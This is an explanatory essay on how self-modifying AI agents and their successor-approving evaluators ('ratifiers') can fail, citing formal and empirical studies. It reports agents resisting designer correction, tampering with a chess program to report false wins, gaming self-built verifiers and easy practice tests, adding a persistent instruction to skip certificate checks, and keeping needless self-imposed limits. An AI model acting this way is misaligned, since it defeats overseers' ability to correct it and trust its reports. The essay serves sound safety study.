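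At each step the agent makes an observation and gets a utility between 0 and 1. A utility n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, so later utilities count for less. Neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on whether it has modified itself, so the agent gets no reward or punishment for self-modification itself.

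Everitt and colleagues compare agents that value their future differently:

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to act in the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present policy | Rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

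Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it fix its own utility at 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because it will then count every position as perfect. A realistic agent doesn't use it, because it judges the change by its present goal of winning and can see that a later self satisfied with any move would lose more games.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, its policy at every later step will choose an action as good as the one the first policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. An optimal policy would not name a next policy that would act badly after some observation. Every observation has nonzero probability under the model, so naming that policy would have a lower expected utility than naming the first policy again. The next policy must therefore also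 choose optimally, and the same argument applies to the one after that.

The agent needs no ratifier here, but only because it can correctly calculate the value of every policy it might adopt, so the Vingean principle never applies.

The theorem also has limits, which Everitt and colleagues point out. It covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might act badly in others. A realistic agent preserves a mistaken goal as faithfully as a good one, and resists designers who try to correct it. If exploring lowers its expected utility, it may modify itself so that it never explores. Although it leaves its utility function alone, it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

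### Agents that make small errors

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps this model but allows imperfect choices. Its agents are ε-optimizers, whose choices have an expected utility at most ε below the best available. The paper assumes that no human can correct the agent and examines the worst case.

By step t, the expected loss from that step onwards can be as large as

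*min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).*

The first quantity comes from discounting. At step 1, the first agent counts a loss of δ that begins at step t as only γ^(t−1) × δ. It may accept any loss that it counts as at most ε, so the actual loss can grow by a factor of 1/γ with every step. The second quantity is the most utility any agent could get from a given step onwards.

Suppose each step is a day in the warehouse, worth 1 if the agent meets both clauses of its goal and 0 if it does nothing. Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1. The most that the agent can get from any day onwards is then 10. Every night the agent installs a successor. All the successors work perfectly up to day 44, and from day 45 on they do nothing. Seen from the first day, this endless idleness costs about 0.097, so the first agent may accept it. The limit on the loss grows as follows:

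| Day | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 10 |

An agent that never modified itself could follow the same schedule and look equally good on day 1. Tětek and colleagues exclude this case by comparing the self-modifying agent with one whose choices are nearly optimal when judged from every day, including day 45. So the damage happens because later versions don't have to meet the first agent's standard again. A ratifier could require them to by judging each successor from the day it takes over, and it would then refuse the idle one.

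Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model because they don't compound as errors in choosing successors can. Suppose an agent always chooses perfectly, but each utility it assigns is wrong by up to ε. Its loss from any day onwards is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.01, this limit is 0.2 out of 10, on both day 1 and day 1,000. By Everitt's theorem, such an agent hands over only to successors that pursue the same slightly mistaken goal equally well. Tětek and colleagues find similar constant limits for an agent that has slightly wrong beliefs about the world or discounts the future too steeply.

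These are worst cases, and the paper does not predict that ordinary agents will decline this fast. It suggests, but does not prove, that more realistic models of limited rationality would show similar growth in the long run. It also questions whether knowing that it makes mistakes would necessarily help the agent, since it would reason about them with the same imperfect judgement.

### A ratifier that stays fixed, and one that changes

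A ratifier needs a standard for judging each successor. If it compares every new planner with the previous one and overlooks losses of up to 1 percent, the planner could lose 63 percent of its original value over 100 changes. Comparing every planner with the first one instead keeps the total loss within 1 percent. This is a good reason to keep both the standard and the ratifier that applies it fixed.

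But a fixed ratifier falls behind as the agents it judges improve. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, give the example of a robot arm learning to grasp. At first it mostly misses, so a simple detector for whether the object has left the table is informative. A better controller might lift the object every time but crush it, and the detector would count each attempt as a success. Similarly, the warehouse tests might check that no robot enters an occupied aisle, because that might be the worst thing the old planner ever did. A cleverer planner could pass those tests while trapping a person in an aisle by parking robots at both ends.

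If the designers upgrade the ratifier, something has to approve the upgrade. The old ratifier is poorly suited to this because it can't detect the failures that the new one is supposed to catch. The warehouse ratifier that reasoned in PA rejected even a replacement that only searched for proofs more effectively. If the agent approved the upgrade, it would control its own examiner. Letting the new ratifier approve itself would be circular. For example, an evaluator that ignores crushed objects will label them as successes and then agree perfectly with its own labels. A separate ratifier for ratifiers would face the same problem when it went out of date.

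Luo and colleagues recommend what they call a *protected success evaluation*, a source of judgements about outcomes that the proposed change can't rewrite. It might combine physical trials that the developers hold back, raw measurements that the system can't edit, dedicated instruments and human review. They also suggest a cycle for updating an evaluator, which they assemble from existing methods for training robots:

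1. Keep the evaluator fixed while the agent is learning from it.
2. Test it against fresh outcomes and a permanent collection of old and new failures.
3. If it misses something, revise it, and state which requirements remain the same and which failures it can now detect.
4. Use the revised evaluator to relabel the stored data, so that old and new judgements are consistent.

The statement in step 3 distinguishes improving a measurement from changing the goal. Adding a force sensor helps the evaluator detect what its designers always wanted, a secure lift without damage. Counting fast lifts as successes even if they crush the object would change the goal.

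In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about software agents. If a system can revise its criteria for success, a higher score may show only that the system now measures something else. They hold that whenever the improvement procedure changes, people must also reassess the evaluations and safeguards for later updates. To assess a new procedure, they propose paired continuations, in which one line of agents keeps the old procedure and another uses the new one, with equal budgets. The comparison needs a standard that anyone can test without relying on the procedure under revision. They list the independence of evaluation as an open problem.

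A protected evaluation is a fixed ratifier, so it doesn't completely escape the dilemma. It can go out of date more slowly, however, because it records outcomes rather than predicting them. A count of warehouse injuries means the same thing however clever the planners become. But the count can reveal a dangerous planner only after someone is hurt, so the company would still need another ratifier to judge planners in advance.

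### Amending the rule for amendments

Lawyers know this dilemma as the question of whether an amendment clause can amend itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross asked it in 1969 about section 88 of Denmark's constitution, which sets out how the constitution can be amended. Ross considered it logically impossible to use section 88 to replace itself, because the old rule would serve as a premise for a new rule that contradicts it. He proposed an unwritten higher rule that people must obey the authority set up by section 88 until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber replied that legal systems do amend their own amendment clauses, and that these changes are valid because people accept them, whether or not formal logic permits it. Under Ross's rule, the warehouse ratifier could appoint any replacement,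 so one bad appointment would corrupt all later ones. Suber's answer depends on people outside the system who can refuse to accept the result.

Constitutions usually make such changes difficult without forbidding them. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes the same approach for buildings where AI agents negotiate for tenants, owners and operators. The agents could change ordinary rules, such as tariffs and temperature ranges, fairly easily. Higher-order rules would govern how they make and repeal the ordinary ones. These higher-order rules would bind every agent, no matter who developed it, and would be *entrenched*, meaning that amending them requires a more demanding procedure. A simulation of the building, which sensors keep up to date, would check the agents' commands before they reached the equipment and block any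 that broke the rules.

Ghoroghi treats the degree of entrenchment as a design choice. Someone has to decide which rules belong at each level, and how hard each level should be to change, without knowing what the future will require. The proposal is a research agenda, so it gives no general answer or experimental results. Ghoroghi also accepts that the simulation may be wrong, because sensors drift and models contain mistakes, so it needs auditors, published limits on its errors, and a way to appeal when it wrongly blocks or permits a command.

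In the warehouse, the company might let the test gate approve new planners, require two managers to approve a change to the tests, and let only its board choose who may sign. This would make it harder to weaken the ratifier by accident or in a hurry. But entrenchment reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections, and correcting a false axiom about the sensors might take months if the axiom were entrenched. If the axiom were an ordinary rule, a harmless-looking change to a sensor setting could alter what the clause about people forbids. Ghoroghi's rules would also bind only agents that the building has admitted, so a program that an admitted agent wrote outside the rules could escape them.

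### Evidence that evaluators fail as agents change

Most of the evidence comes from robots and simulated robots. Luo and colleagues describe PlayWorld, in which a robot's controller practises inside a learned model of the world. If the controller trains against the same model for too long, its reward inside the model can keep rising while its success on the real robot falls, because it has learned to exploit small errors in the model. In another system, FIERCE, the developers updated the evaluator as the controller improved. This gave better results than a frozen evaluator, though the comparison rests on a single random seed. Luo and colleagues also cite a simulated study in which an agent revised its skills for 123 rounds. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed the target task, partly because it had optimized for the evaluator's errors.

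Statistical guarantees don't necessarily prevent this. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot controllers, describes a failure detector called SAFE, which reads a controller's internal signals. Its developers calibrate it on known tasks to limit how often it flags a successful attempt as a failure. This guarantee can fail on new tasks, which a more capable successor is likely to attempt. The survey adds that such detectors measure whether behaviour looks familiar or reliable to the controller rather than whether the task succeeded.

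The survey by Luo and colleagues reports that one agent's saved verifier was wrong on 91 percent of the later attempts that it passed. The figure is from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models that write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In one part of the study, the agents practised in simulation without instructions or an outside judge, so they had to build their own tests of success. In its first session, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus built a verifier to check whether it had put an object in the right place. It calibrated the verifier on 16 attempts. Only three were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the calibration couldn't show whether the verifier would detect an object that had moved to the wrong place.

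The verifier then passed 699 attempts. Because the agent stopped once the verifier reported success, 637 of these attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verifier's verdict as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run's final success rate was 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent for two runs with the same setup but without this verifier.

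The original study shows that later versions can inherit a bad check and never re-examine it, but it does not clearly show that a good check got worse. The 91 percent figure is the share of errors among attempts that the verifier passed, not among everything it judged. One run also cannot establish how much harm the verifier did, because runs with identical setups sometimes had very different results. Two runs with another model differed by 20.9 percentage points.

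The same study includes a test on real robots that became misleading because the agent controlled its difficulty. The agents practised each task, rearranging the objects themselves between attempts, and practice normally ended after ten successes in a row. Six runs reached ten. A human operator then set up ten new scenes for each of these runs. Only one run succeeded in all ten scenes, and two succeeded in only four each. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. The Opus agent had started only 10 of its 64 practice attempts with the block more than 90 degrees out of place, but 6 of the operator's 10 scenes started that way. No one had changed the ten-success rule, but it had become easier to satisfy because the agent rarely gave itself hard cases.

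An inherited rule can also be too strict. After practice, an agent running on Claude Fable set itself a maximum reach of 0.49 metres with the gripper pointing straight down. It could have reached 0.56 metres by tilting the gripper 15 degrees, but it never tested the limit again, and it failed in two scenes where objects lay beyond that limit. Wang and colleagues found that most of the final programs' failures and partial successes on the real robots involved limits, rules or movements that the agents had chosen themselves. If a ratifier's rules came from early incidents in the same way, it could keep refusing good changes long after the reason for a rule had disappeared.

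A flaw can also outlast the test that introduced it. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on HyperAgents, a system in which one agent modifies both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters tampered with the benchmark so that some tasks used untrustworthy security certificates. The improving agent then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks when connecting to websites. Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Repairing a ratifier therefore doesn't undo the changes it has already approved. After an upgrade, the new ratifier should re-examine the agent it inherits as well as the next proposal.

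### How far present systems write their successors

In another part of the *SEAR* study, an agent did build something to act in its place. It wrote programs to control a robot, then trained a separate neural network for the same tasks on the programs' successful runs. Compared with the programs it learned from, the network did better on 15 of 305 simulated tasks, equally well on 164 and worse on 126. The network could not train a successor of its own, so the chain ended with it.

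The code and notes one agent saves can also help or harm another. On the study's hardest simulated tasks, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9 percent of the time with no saved code or notes, 42.4 percent with its own, and 60.6 percent with Claude Opus's. The model was the same in all three conditions, which suggests that a ratifier should examine what a successor inherits as well as its program.

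Luo and colleagues found no experiment on physical systems that isolated a recursive gain, in which an improved improver caused further improvement. For software agents, the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of HyperAgents did compare self-modifying agents with a fixed version that makes all the changes. Their agents wrote successors by revising code, not by training a new language model.

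AI companies also use their models to help develop the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the company switched to newer rating models during that time, part of the rise could come from a change in how they rate. Leading research is also different from approving a successor, so the figure does not mean that Claude decides which model Anthropic trains or releases.

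OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring a safety case before a frontier model's training may continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. This would put a ratifier inside the process of training a successor, so developers could stop before the new model was finished. Someone would still have to judge the safety case, and if AI systems lead a growing share of the research, they may also produce a growing share of the evidence.
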